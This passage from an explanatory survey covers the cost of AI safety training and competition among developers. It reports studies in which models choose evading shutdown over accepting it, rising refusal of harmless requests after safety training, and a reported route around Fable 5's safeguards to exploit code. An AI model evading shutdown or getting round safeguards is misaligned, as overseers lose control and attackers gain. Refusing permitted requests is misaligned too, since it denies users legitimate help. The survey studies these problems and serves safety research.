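Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and these are the models for which Huang and colleagues reported the largest losses. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, tested how much of the loss depends on the training method. They compared three methods that draw on the same collection of harmful and harmless requests:

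- **SafeChain** trains the model to imitate safe answers from a larger model.
- **ThinkSafe** trains the model to imitate its own answers. For harmful requests, it generates these under an instruction to refuse and keeps only the safe ones.
- **OPSA** lets the model answer without any such instruction. At each step, a frozen copy that does see a safety instruction supplies its own probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word), and training moves the model towards them.

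The third method exists because the first few tokens of an answer largely determine whether a model complies. Fu and colleagues found that a copy with a safety instruction differed from the original model mostly in the first ten tokens of an answer to a harmful request. Imitation gives every token equal weight, so it also changes much that has little to do with refusing. OPSA changes the model very little where its predictions already match those of its copy.

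Each reasoning score below is an average over five tests of mathematics, science and coding. Each harm rate is the average share of harmful answers on three safety tests.

| | Reasoning, 0.6 billion parameters | Harm rate, 0.6 billion | Reasoning, 8 billion parameters | Harm rate, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 before training | 51.7 | 65.9% | 84.0 | 27.3% |
| SafeChain | 39.1 | 46.7% | 84.3 | 34.0% |
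| ThinkSafe | 44.3 | 19.0% | 83.3 | 1.1% |
| OPSA | 48.0 | 15.4% | 86.6 | 1.9% |

Of the methods compared, SafeChain lowered the smaller model's reasoning score the most, by 12.7 points, and also produced the least safe model. OPSA produced a safer model that scored 9 points higher on reasoning than SafeChain's, so the safety requirement can't account for those 9 points of the loss. The other 3.7 points may or may not be avoidable.

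The larger model's improvement under OPSA came entirely from coding, while its scores for mathematics and science fell slightly. The improvement may have little to do with safety, because SafeChain raised one of the two coding scores by almost as much without making the model safer. OPSA was also not safer in every respect, since attacks that kept rewriting a request in response to the model's answers succeeded more often against OPSA than against ThinkSafe on three of the five models.

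### Updates that leave general abilities alone

Another approach is to remove from each training step the changes that would harm general abilities. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to a model's weights. Let W be the matrix of one layer's weights, and K the matrix of inputs the layer receives when the model works on ordinary tasks. The layer's output is WK. If safety training changes W by Δ, the output becomes WK + ΔK, so it stays the same whenever ΔK = 0. Niu and colleagues call the set of changes that meet this condition the null space of K.

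The method collects K from 1,000 examples of common-sense, mathematics and coding tasks. It then removes the part of each safety update that would change the layer's output on those examples. In practice, almost every direction has some effect on the output, so the method protects only those with a noticeable effect.

One safety training method reduced the share of harmful requests that succeeded on a test from 7.5% to 0.2% for Llama3-8B and from 13.8% to 0.5% for Qwen2.5-7B. None of Qwen's seven capability scores fell by as much as a tenth of a point. Llama's score for following instructions dropped from 96.2 to 93.2, but none of its other six scores fell by more than a point. An older method, SafeRLHF, lowered the same Llama model's score on school mathematics from 75.4 to 51.7 and raised the success rate of harmful requests to 41.3%. A large loss of capability is therefore not evidence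 that a model has become safer.

Niu and colleagues also found that increasing the number of protected examples in their method from 500 to 2,000 preserved more of the models' general ability but made them less safe. This trade-off is to be expected from Young's formula, because a larger protected space leaves less room to improve safety without reducing general ability.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) project updates differently in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*. They take small samples of general tasks and calculate which direction of change in the weights would most affect performance on each sample. They then remove the components along these directions from every safety update. The table compares this method with standard two-stage training, first on examples of safe answers and then on pairs of better and worse answers. Higher scores are better on both tests.

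| | Following instructions (IFEval) | Safety (WildChat) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 64.3 | 16.0 |
| Standard safety training | 51.9 | 65.8 |
| With projection | 64.0 | 63.6 |
| Llama3.1-8B before training | 67.3 | 15.8 |
| Standard safety training | 43.3 | 59.4 |
| With projection | 57.7 | 45.8 |

For Qwen, projection prevented nearly all of the loss in instruction following and lowered safety by about two points. However, the model's score on a test of general knowledge fell from 73.5 to 70.6, slightly further than under standard training. For Llama, projection recovered 14 of the 24 lost points but lowered safety by nearly as many. The two goals may really conflict in Llama, or the method may have protected directions it didn't need to.

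In one of Sun and colleagues' experiments, the relevant directions evidently moved during training, contrary to Young's assumption that they stay fixed. Standard training on pairs of answers lowered Qwen's score on a test of short factual questions from 3.3 to 1.6. Projection brought the score back to 3.4 when the method recalculated the protected directions every five steps, but when it calculated them only once, the score was 1.5, no better than without projection. A tax rate that a developer measures before training may therefore soon be out of date.

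Projection also affects training time. When Sun and colleagues trained on answer examples alone, it increased the time from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes. Mixing general data into the safety training, an older remedy, took 4 hours 5 minutes. For Llama, Niu and colleagues' method took 85 seconds per step, compared with 108 for the standard method, because it omits the usual drift penalty.

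### Teaching safe behaviour before safety training

All these methods start with a finished model. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) instead changed the text a model first learns from. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters and added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behave well when facing high-stakes decisions. They then gave the models scenarios with a choice between two actions, such as accepting a shutdown or evading it.

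Models trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, while those also trained on the added documents chose it 9% of the time. In scenarios for which the researchers had written no documents, the rate fell from 40% to 6%. Removing most discussion of AI from the training text lowered the 45% rate only to 31%. The benefit of the added documents remained after later safety training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, a model with both the documents and the safety training chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for a model with only the safety training.

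The average score on seven capability tests fell from 0.49 to 0.45. When Tice and colleagues added the documents only in the last tenth or hundredth of the initial training, the average was 0.47. Late addition also saves compute because a developer can apply it to an existing model, whereas training one of these models from scratch took about 20,000 hours on a high-end chip.

It is unclear how much of the lost capability the documents caused. Tice and colleagues lacked the resources to repeat the training with different random starting points, so they don't know how much the scores would vary by chance. The developers of the ordinary text had also tuned it on several of the same tests, so adding almost anything else might have lowered the scores. The documents' content doesn't obviously conflict with arithmetic or common sense.

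### Whether the loss shrinks in larger models

Young predicts that part of the alignment tax will disappear as models grow. Suppose that a capability has nothing to do with safety, so that its direction is random relative to v. In d dimensions, the squares of a random unit vector's d coordinates add up to 1, so each averages 1/d. One unrelated capability therefore adds about 1/d to the tax rate by accident, and m of them add about m/d. If other capabilities overlap with safety because of what the tasks involve, they contribute a fixed amount τ₀, so that

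τ ≈ τ₀ + m/d.

With τ₀ = 0.32 and 40 unrelated capabilities, the tax rate falls from 0.36 in 1,000 dimensions to 0.33 in 4,000. The cost-free safety gain for B = 1 rises from 0.80 to 0.82 and cannot exceed √0.68 (just under 0.825). If the number of unrelated capabilities grows in proportion to the number of dimensions d, the accidental part of the tax rate doesn't fall either. Because τ₀ is also a sum of squares, the part of the tax rate that remains, τ₀, may come from capabilities that support safety.

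Larger models sometimes lose less performance from safety training, but not consistently. In Fu and colleagues' tests of Qwen3 models, SafeChain lowered average reasoning scores by 12.7 points at 0.6 billion parameters and 5.1 points at 1.7 billion, and hardly changed them at 8 billion. This fits Bai and colleagues' early finding that RLHF harmed mainly small models. But in another family of models, the loss under SafeChain grew from 1.4 points at 1.5 billion parameters to 3.5 points at 8 billion. When Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on answer examples, instruction-following scores fell by 5.4 points at 0.5 billion parameters, 3.3 at 3 billion and 7.0 at 7 billion.

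These results don't test Young's formula directly, because models of different sizes also start with different levels of safety and ability. A direct test would measure the overlap between safety and a single capability in many models of one family and check whether that overlap levels off.

### Losses that ability tests miss

Mathematics and coding tests contain few requests that a cautious model would refuse, so they can't show whether a model refuses too much. Fu and colleagues measured refusals separately. Safety training with OPSA slightly raised the average reasoning score of the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, from 71.4 to 72.0, but it also raised the share of harmless requests that the model refused in one test from zero to 21%.

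Some of this lost performance may come from the requirement to refuse harmful requests. A model that can't reliably tell harmful requests from harmless ones can answer fewer harmful requests only by refusing more harmless ones. Courts with imperfect risk scores face a similar tradeoff, since preventing more crime means detaining more people who would not have offended. A model that is better at telling requests apart faces less of a tradeoff. The training method also matters. With ThinkSafe, the same model refused only 8% of those harmless requests, but it also answered harmful ones more often.

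Training a model to match people's preferences can also damage its calibration. Models trained this way tend to be overconfident and give less varied answers. Averaging the weights from before and after this training can restore much of the calibration, and some of the averaged models are more accurate than either original, so greater accuracy doesn't require this loss of calibration.

Averaging may not preserve safety. When Sun and colleagues averaged the weights of Qwen2.5-7B from before and after two-stage safety training, its instruction-following score recovered from 51.9 to 60.4, but its WildChat safety score fell from 65.8 to 50.0. A method that recovers capability by moving the model back towards its unsafe original may only be trading safety for capability.

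### Removing a capability on purpose

No training method can avoid the loss of an ability that the developer wants to remove. Developers can remove an ability by leaving the relevant material out of the training data. Tice and colleagues cite earlier work in which strict filtering of this kind kept models from learning chosen technical topics. If a developer filters out material about cyberattacks, a lower score on a hacking test is a sign that the filtering worked.

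Filtering may remove only part of such an ability. Attacking a computer system takes general skill in programming and reasoning, which the model can learn from other material. Removing that skill too would make the model much worse at ordinary software work. Young expects similar overlaps in chemistry, where the knowledge needed to make useful compounds also helps in making dangerous ones, and in persuasive writing, which uses many of the same skills as manipulation.

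A narrower safety requirement can reduce the loss in usefulness. A model that must be unable to attack computer systems is also less useful for defending them, because defenders look for the same weaknesses as attackers. If the model only has to refuse attackers, it can keep the skill, as long as it can tell who is asking and nobody can remove its refusals. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't count on the second condition, because anyone who downloads them can train the model to comply.

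## Safety constraints that fall unequally on competing firms

The effect of a safety constraint on competition depends on which firms it applies to as well as on how much it lowers performance. Suppose two developers' models score 84 and 80 on a test that decides which one customers buy. A rule that lowers both scores by 5 points leaves the first developer ahead, but if the rule applies only to that developer, its score drops to 79 and it falls behind. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that firms that invest heavily in reducing risks may be at a disadvantage. For example, a developer that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival.

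### One model with two targets

Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Safety vs. Performance*, study a market with two companies, an incumbent and an entrant. Each trains a model whose output is a weighted sum of the numbers in its input. Every input has two target outputs, one that is best for performance and one that is best for safety. A model's performance loss is the average squared distance between its outputs and the performance targets, and its safety loss is the same average for the safety targets.

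Each company starts with unlabelled inputs. It labels a share α of them with the performance target and the rest with the safety target. It then fits one model to all the labels by ridge regression, which penalises large weights so that the model doesn't fit quirks of the data. The company chooses α and the strength of the penalty to minimise its performance loss, but its reputation suffers if its safety loss exceeds a limit.

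Jagadeesan and colleagues assume that the incumbent's limit is stricter than the entrant's, for two reasons. Some regulation places heavier duties on developers that train with the most computing power, as President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI did before President Trump revoked it. A large company's model also answers far more queries, so the public is more likely to discover its failures.

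### The frontier with unlimited data

With unlimited data, the company needs no penalty on large weights, and the model that best fits the mixed labels is a weighted average of the two targets. For each input, it outputs α times the performance target plus 1 − α times the safety target. If α is 0.7, the output lies 30% of the way from the performance target to the safety target. Let L* be the average squared distance between the targets. The losses are squared distances too, so

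performance loss = (1 − α)²L* and safety loss = α²L*.

Taking square roots and adding them removes α:

√(performance loss) + √(safety loss) = √L*.

This is a Pareto frontier, and even a more flexible kind of model could not get past it. By the triangle inequality, the distances from the model's outputs to the two targets must add up to at least the distance between the targets. The same argument gave the lower bound for demographic parity.

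When L* is 1, the frontier gives these losses:

| Safety limit | Share of data labelled for performance | Performance loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 100% | 0 |
| 0.81 | 90% | 0.01 |
| 0.49 | 70% | 0.09 |
| 0.25 | 50% | 0.25 |

The first steps towards safety reduce performance very little, and later steps reduce it more. The analysis covers limits no stricter than 0.25, because it assumes that both companies can label at least half their data for performance. There is no performance loss if the limit is at least L*, or if the two targets coincide, which makes L* zero.

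### How an entrant can overtake the incumbent

In the model, all users choose whichever company performs better. Jagadeesan and colleagues ask how much data the entrant needs to match the incumbent's performance.

In the first case, an incumbent has unlimited data and an entrant has no safety limit. The incumbent's safety limit lowers the best performance it can reach, and more data can't reduce that loss. The entrant labels all its data for performance, so its loss comes only from having too little data. That loss shrinks towards zero in proportion to N^(−0.34), where N is the number of data points and 0.34 is an exponent from earlier measurements of language models. At some finite N, the entrant's loss falls below the incumbent's, so an entrant with limited data can outperform an incumbent with unlimited data.

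The amount of data the entrant needs depends heavily on the incumbent's safety limit. With L* = 1 and ignoring constants, relaxing the limit from 0.25 to 0.49 multiplies that amount by about 20, and relaxing it to 0.81 multiplies it by a further factor of 640. So an incumbent that loses only a little performance to its safety limit is very hard to overtake.

If the incumbent's data are limited too, the effect of adding more depends on how much it already has:

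| Incumbent's dataset | Exponent | Extra data the entrant needs when the incumbent's data grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 1 | 10 times as much |
| Medium | 0.75 | 5.6 times as much |
| Large | 0 | None |

With a small dataset, the incumbent's main problem is a lack of data. Its safety labels do little harm, so the entrant gains nothing from its freedom. With a medium dataset, the incumbent needs a stronger penalty on large weights to avoid overfitting to the safety labels. Because of this penalty, its loss shrinks only in proportion to N^(−0.25), where N is the dataset size. With a large dataset, the incumbent is already close to the frontier, and further data hardly help.

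The entrant's advantage shrinks if it faces a safety limit of its own. Suppose the incumbent again has unlimited data and a limit of 0.64, while the entrant's limit is 0.81. If the entrant also had unlimited data, the incumbent's performance loss would be 0.04 and the entrant's 0.01, a difference of 0.03. Halving this difference multiplies the data the entrant needs by about 8 when the difference is large, and by 15 or more when it is small. If both companies have the same limit, no finite amount of data lets the entrant catch up with an incumbent that has unlimited data.

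Jagadeesan and colleagues conclude that closer scrutiny of dominant companies can make a market more competitive, but they warn of a "race to the bottom for safety". In an extreme case that their model allows, the incumbent's limit is 0.49 and an unconstrained entrant overtakes it. Every user then moves to the entrant's model, which has a safety loss of 1, so the incumbent's limit makes no user safer.

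### Testing the model's assumptions

The linear model may overstate how much safety and performance conflict in a language model. It gives one output per input, so wherever the two targets differ, moving towards one means moving away from the other. But a language model can refuse a harmful request and still answer a mathematics question as well as before. If the targets agree on 99% of requests and their squared distance on the rest is 1, L* is 0.01. The incumbent can then lose at most 0.01 in performance, and an entrant needs about 13,000 times as much data to exploit that loss as to exploit a loss of 0.25.

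Jagadeesan and colleagues acknowledge that some safety goals don't fit their model. If a single model can do well on every objective, an incumbent with unlimited data keeps all its users, however strict its safety constraint. Part of an incumbent's disadvantage may come from a poor method of safety training, since the losses measured in language models vary widely between methods. The incumbent can recover that part by switching to a better method.

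The main analysis also measures each company's safety as if the company had unlimited data, so a small dataset harms only the entrant's performance. A real entrant with little data might break its safety limit by mistake. An appendix drops this simplification. A finite amount of data is still enough, and the other results hold in weaker forms.

The assumption that users care only about performance matters more. Suppose users want to minimise performance loss plus w times safety loss. On the frontier, the best model for them has α = 1/(1 + w). If w is at least 0.43, this model already meets a limit of 0.49, so the incumbent loses nothing by obeying the limit. A company that sells to hospitals or banks may be in this position, but one whose customers don't notice safety failures is not. Users also differ in which tasks they care about, so an entrant might succeed by specialising, even without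 a looser limit.

Finally, the model treats reputational harm as a fixed threshold. A company below the threshold loses nothing, so it has no reason to be safer than required. In practice, the harm may grow with the severity of a failure and depend on who discovers it. The threshold can also change after a company enters the market. An entrant that wins the incumbent's users will probably attract the incumbent's scrutiny and then have to meet the stricter threshold with less data, so the model's conditions for entering the market don't establish that a company can stay in it.

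### Dividing safety spending along a supply chain

Safety costs can also fall unequally on firms that trade with each other. Many companies build products on an outside provider's language model, and either side can pay to make the product safer. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies one provider that serves several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer customers. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers.

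In this model, the cost of safety is financial. Tsoy assumes that firms already aim for the most profitable balance between safety and usefulness, and that more safety data only brings them closer to that balance. Firms bear no direct cost from accidents, but they can charge more for safer models.

The provider first decides how much safety data to collect, then negotiates a fee with each agency. Each agency decides how much safety data of its own to add, and the agencies compete for customers. The provider's data are less relevant to an agency's work than the agency's own data, so n of the provider's examples are worth only n^ρ of the agency's, where ρ is between 0 and 1.

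An agency adds data until another example would cost more than the accidents it prevents. This gives the agency a target level of safety that doesn't depend on the provider, and it pays only for whatever the provider has left undone. Suppose ρ is 0.5 and the target is 100 of the agency's own examples:

| Examples the provider collects | What they are worth to each agency | Examples each agency adds | Total |
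|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| 3,600 | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| 14,400 | 120 | 0 | 120 |

Extra spending by the provider therefore saves the agencies money at first and makes their products safer only once it exceeds their target.

Competition between the agencies raises their safety spending above the level that would maximise the industry's combined profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from its rivals, which is a gain for the agency but not for the industry. With five agencies and services that are moderately easy to substitute (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), a reduction in one agency's costs is worth 2.3 times as much to that agency as to the industry. Competition also pushes safety spending down, because it lowers profits and leaves each agency with less business to protect. Adding more agencies reduces each one's target.

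If welfare is measured as consumers' gains plus profits, five such agencies spend too little on safety and ten spend too much. But this measure leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to consumers, so spending that looks excessive may still be worthwhile.

The provider has a weaker incentive because it has to share the benefits. If it charges a flat subscription and has the same bargaining power as each agency, it receives half the gain from its own safety work. With ρ = 0.5, and as long as the agencies are adding data too, it collects only a quarter of the examples that would maximise the industry's profit. The agencies make up the difference, so their products are no less safe, but each pays separately for work the provider could have done once. They would all gain by paying the provider to do more, but they don't reach that agreement when they negotiate one by one.

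A regulator can change who pays without changing how safe the products are. If it requires the provider to collect a minimum amount of safety data, the agencies cut their own spending, and total safety rises only if the minimum takes it above their target. A minimum standard for the finished products raises spending if it is above that target and otherwise has no effect. If either rule is too strict, the agencies may stop using the model or the provider may leave the market. Tsoy finds no case in which a minimum standard lowers safety investment, but in an earlier model by Laufer and colleagues, with one provider and one firm, weak regulation can lower it.

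Tsoy's analysis excludes catastrophic risks and assumes the agencies are alike. It also models only one provider, so it can't show what happens when a careful provider loses customers to a careless one.

### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026

On 9 June 2026, the AI developer Anthropic released two versions of its most capable model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it to defend against cyberattacks. Three days later, the US government used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from both.

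Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. A developer that already verified its customers' nationality could have kept serving the American ones, so the same order would have hurt it less.

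The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. The order didn't apply to those models.

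If Anthropic is right, the order put one company at a disadvantage and did little to keep the reported capability from attackers. But Anthropic ran the tests itself, had an interest in the result, and covered only the reported technique. Fable shares its underlying model with Mythos, which Anthropic describes as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model. A broader way around Fable's safeguards might have given attackers capabilities that no rival's model could.

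OpenAI soon faced a milder form of the restrictions. On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to a group that included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). On the same day, the government asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the general public, and OpenAI did so. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) also reports this request. OpenAI had to delay a wider launch, whereas Anthropic had to withdraw a product that customers were already using. The government lifted the controls on Anthropic on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. By 8 July, OpenAI reportedly had approval for a broad launch.

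Bove judges that the return of both models restored the market roughly to its state before the order, but some of the burden on Anthropic remained. The company had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the reported technique. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic also promised the government early access to new models, staff to help with testing and computing power for research. Its rivals gain an advantage to the extent that they don't take on similar burdens.

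The episode partly fits the market-entry model, since the strictest limit fell on a prominent company with an especially capable product. However, the company best placed to benefit was another large developer rather than a small entrant. Anthropic didn't know the limit in advance, and the government's letter gave no details of its concern, so the company could not have chosen the best-performing model that would satisfy the limit. A developer in this position, like a learner that has to estimate an unknown risk limit, has reason to leave a wide margin, which can mean refusing more harmless requests.

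That uncertainty continued after the models returned. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that the administration finalised a voluntary framework for the most capable models in early August but did not publish it. It also warns that a president could block one company's model while letting a competitor release its own. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI…* that it was still unclear which models the framework covered.

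Anthropic has called for strong regulation "applied equally across frontier model developers". Equal treatment would reduce the disadvantage to any one company, but the standard itself could still be excessive. Anthropic argued in its June statement that releases of new models would essentially stop if the government held every leading developer to the standard behind the order.

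## Whether competing developers adopt safe methods

Developers that all face the same rules, or no rules at all, still have to decide how much safety to pay for. The usual argument that they will pay for too little has three premises:

1. Safety makes a developer's system later or less capable.
2. Rivals gain from whatever the careful developer gives up.
3. If an unsafe system causes a disaster, much of the harm falls on others.

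Each developer then chooses less safety than they would all choose together.

A small example shows how this works. Two developers compete for a prize worth 1, and each chooses the performance of its system. A developer's chance of winning is its share of their combined performance. If the winning system has performance p, it causes a disaster with probability p/90, and then nobody gets the prize. A developer with performance p and a rival with performance q can therefore expect to gain

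p/(p + q) × (1 − p/90).

| Own performance | Rival's performance | Chance of winning | Risk if it wins | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0.33 |
| 15 | 30 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 0.28 |
| 15 | 15 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 0.42 |

Both choosing 30 is an equilibrium because neither can gain by changing its choice alone. Both would be better off at 15, but each would then be tempted to raise its performance to about 25. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the leading AI companies as being in this position. It quotes Leo Gao of OpenAI, who argues that survival depends on developers coordinating to slow down.

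### Whether safety slows a developer down

Some safety training methods hardly lower a language model's test scores. Safety research takes computing power, but a developer doesn't have to divert it from the work that makes its models more capable.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models one leading lab during a "takeoff", the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the lab uses 50% of its computing power to make models more capable, 5% for safety research and 45% to serve customers. The takeoff then lasts 18 months, and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. If the lab moves some computing power from serving customers to safety research, mostly early in the takeoff, the probability falls to 51% and every new capability still arrives on its original date. Customers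 lose about two months' worth of service. If the probability at full speed is instead 25%, the same change lowers it to 14%.

The starting probabilities are assumptions, so these figures only illustrate the mechanism. The lab may also lose customers who get less service, but Gan's model has no rival lab for them to go to.

### What a lead is worth

How much safety a developer gives up depends on how close its rivals are and how much it minds losing. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built a simple model of this tradeoff in 2016, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates. Each developer has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows development, so a developer's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner avoids disaster with a probability equal to its safety level. If it does, it receives 1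 and every other developer receives 1 − e, where e measures how much they mind losing. If there is a disaster, every developer receives 0.

Suppose everyone knows that the leader's capability exceeds its closest rival's by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the rival can win by choosing slightly less than s − Δ. It would then expect about s − Δ instead of (1 − e)s, which is an improvement whenever es is greater than Δ. The leader therefore chooses the highest safety level that doesn't invite this move:

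s = Δ/e, or 1 if Δ is greater than e.

With a lead of 0.3 and rivals that care only about winning (e = 1), safety is 0.3 and the probability of disaster is 70%. If they mind losing half as much, the probability falls to 40%. Two equally capable developers choose no safety, which makes disaster certain. Real developers don't know each other's capabilities this precisely, so this extreme result is less informative than the finding that safety falls as a lead shrinks.

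Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate the effect of labs wanting to win from the effect of their sharing the harm. In the paper, three labs go through the same 18-month takeoff, and a catastrophe at any of them destroys the stakes of all three. Under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, the takeoff would last 69 months and the probability of catastrophe would be about 4% instead of 75%. Removing the contest for the prize first, while each lab still ignores part of the harm it causes, closes more than 90% of this gap. The contest's share of the gap depends on which factor is removed first, and it averages 65% over the two orders. That average is 44% if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25%.

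These percentages depend on an assumption about how fast labs race. Gan assumes that racing labs put half their computing power into capability research, then sets the strength of competition to the level that makes this their best choice. At that speed, one more month of delay would lower the cumulative hazard by 0.083. Impatience and the neglected share of the harm would lead a lab to refuse only delays that lower the hazard by less than 0.0075 a month, so competition has to account for the rest of the gap. The calculation shows how strong competition must be to make the assumed speed rational, but it doesn't measure its actual strength.

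If every lab published its findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, and in Gan's model they would all slow to the coordinated pace. In practice, labs publish late and keep some research private, and what they publish also reaches foreign rivals.

Developers also accept more risk when they have more competitors. In the example with a prize of 1, five developers would each accept a 44% risk, compared with 33% for two. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, similarly find that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts it from safety towards speed. A regulator that lets a new firm into the market by limiting only the incumbent could therefore increase the risk of disaster.

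When more than a certain number of firms compete, they keep racing even though each expects to be worse off once artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking) arrives. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe harms a firm whether or not it takes part, so it may as well try to win. Below that number, giving each firm more resources can make the outcome safer, because firms spend some of them on safety, but above it, extra resources make the outcome more dangerous.

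### Who bears the disaster

In all the racing models so far, a disaster harms every developer, but developers don't consider the public's losses when making decisions. Their own losses can still be enough to make them slow down.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study two profit-seeking firms that can change their speed at any time. A safety threshold, which stands for the state of safety research and of institutions, rises at a fixed rate that is slower than the firms' top speed. Whenever the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both face a risk of disaster, which would end both firms' profits for good. The equilibria depend on how large that risk is:

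- At low risk, both firms race.
- At intermediate risk, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Pacing means that firms level with each other at the threshold advance only as fast as safety does.
- At high risk, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

Suppose that racing together would raise each firm's profits by 20% a year, and that safety advances at half the firms' top speed. Pacing would raise profits by 10% a year. If the risk above the threshold is constant, pacing together is worth more to the firms than racing together only if racing carries a hazard of more than about 10% a year. Even then, a firm may abandon pacing if it would gain enough by pulling ahead.

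Both outcomes can be stable because the risk depends only on the more advanced firm. A firm whose rival is racing can't lower the risk by pausing, so it might as well race. Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is harder to sustain when a firm can hide new capabilities for a while, because it can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

Sharing the harm makes racing more attractive, but developers may race even when each bears its own risk. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race in which only the developer that cuts corners can suffer the resulting setback. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested a similar game on people. Participants played in pairs and chose Safe or Unsafe development each round. Safe moved them forward one step, while Unsafe moved them 1.5 steps and gave a higher immediate payoff.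 The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of ending it. A participant who won or tied could then suffer a setback. The probability of a setback rose with the participant's own share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

If players must choose between always being safe and always being unsafe, the game has the same three ranges as Fudenberg and Koh's model. Fernández Domingos and Han calculate that the unsafe outcome is the only equilibrium when the maximum risk is below 0.515. Both outcomes are equilibria between 0.515 and 0.921, and only the safe outcome is an equilibrium above 0.921.

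The researchers expected people to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was higher, but found no difference between the 60% and 90% groups. Either outcome is stable at both risk levels, which may partly explain this. Participants' general willingness to take risks didn't predict their choices either.

An opponent's behaviour was a better predictor. In the fullest analysis, the odds that a participant would choose Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just done so. The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. Among participants who had just chosen Safe against a Safe opponent, those who were further behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result is statistically significant only when the analysis also controls for first-round choices. For participants who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates are slightly in the opposite direction. The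 researchers had not planned any of these analyses in advance.

### Whether cheaper safety lowers risk

Developers would probably adopt a safety method that reduces performance only slightly, but adopting it doesn't guarantee a safer outcome.

In the example with a prize of 1, suppose a breakthrough halves the risk at every level of performance, so that a system with performance p causes a disaster with probability p/180. A developer that adopts it alone and changes nothing else raises its expected gain from 0.33 to 0.42, so both adopt it. But the lower risk also makes it worthwhile for each developer to raise its performance, and either would lose out if only the other did. In the new equilibrium, both choose a performance of 60 instead of 30, and the risk is again one third.

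The two effects cancel exactly because only relative performance decides who wins. When both developers double their performance, their chances of winning stay the same and the breakthrough's whole benefit goes into more capable systems. Customers may gain from this, but the probability of disaster doesn't change.

This is an extreme case of what the group Modeling Cooperation calls risk compensation, in which people take more risk when an activity becomes safer. The group built an interactive tool for a model by Trager, Bova and colleagues, in which companies choose between safety and performance and benefit from their systems only if they avoid a disaster. In that model, competition can cancel the whole benefit of a safety breakthrough and can even raise the total risk, though the latter happens only under assumptions that Modeling Cooperation considers unlikely to hold.

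Modeling Cooperation also describes an exception. If companies are already close to the highest performance they can reach, they can't use a breakthrough to go further, so it makes their systems safer. In the example, suppose no developer can exceed a performance of 45:

| Risk per point of performance | Performance each developer chooses | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1/90 | 30 | 33% |
| 1/180 | 45 | 25% |
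| 1/360 | 45 | 12.5% |

The first breakthrough helps only partly, while the second halves the risk. Small safety improvements may therefore help least when developers are already somewhat careful, because careful developers can still gain performance.

A method that fixes a flaw common to all systems can reduce risk more reliably than one that makes each increase in capability less dangerous. Suppose there is no limit on performance, p, but every system carries a fixed 15% risk in addition to p/90. The developers choose a performance of 25.5, and the total risk is about 43%. If a method removes the fixed risk, they raise their performance to 30, and the total risk falls to 33%. The higher performance adds back five of the 15 percentage points removed, leaving a net reduction of ten.

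Cheaper computing power has a similarly mixed effect, since developers can spend it on either goal. In the model of Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, a developer's performance p and its odds s of not causing a disaster are

p = B × (computing power for performance)^β

s = A × (computing power for safety)^α / p^θ.

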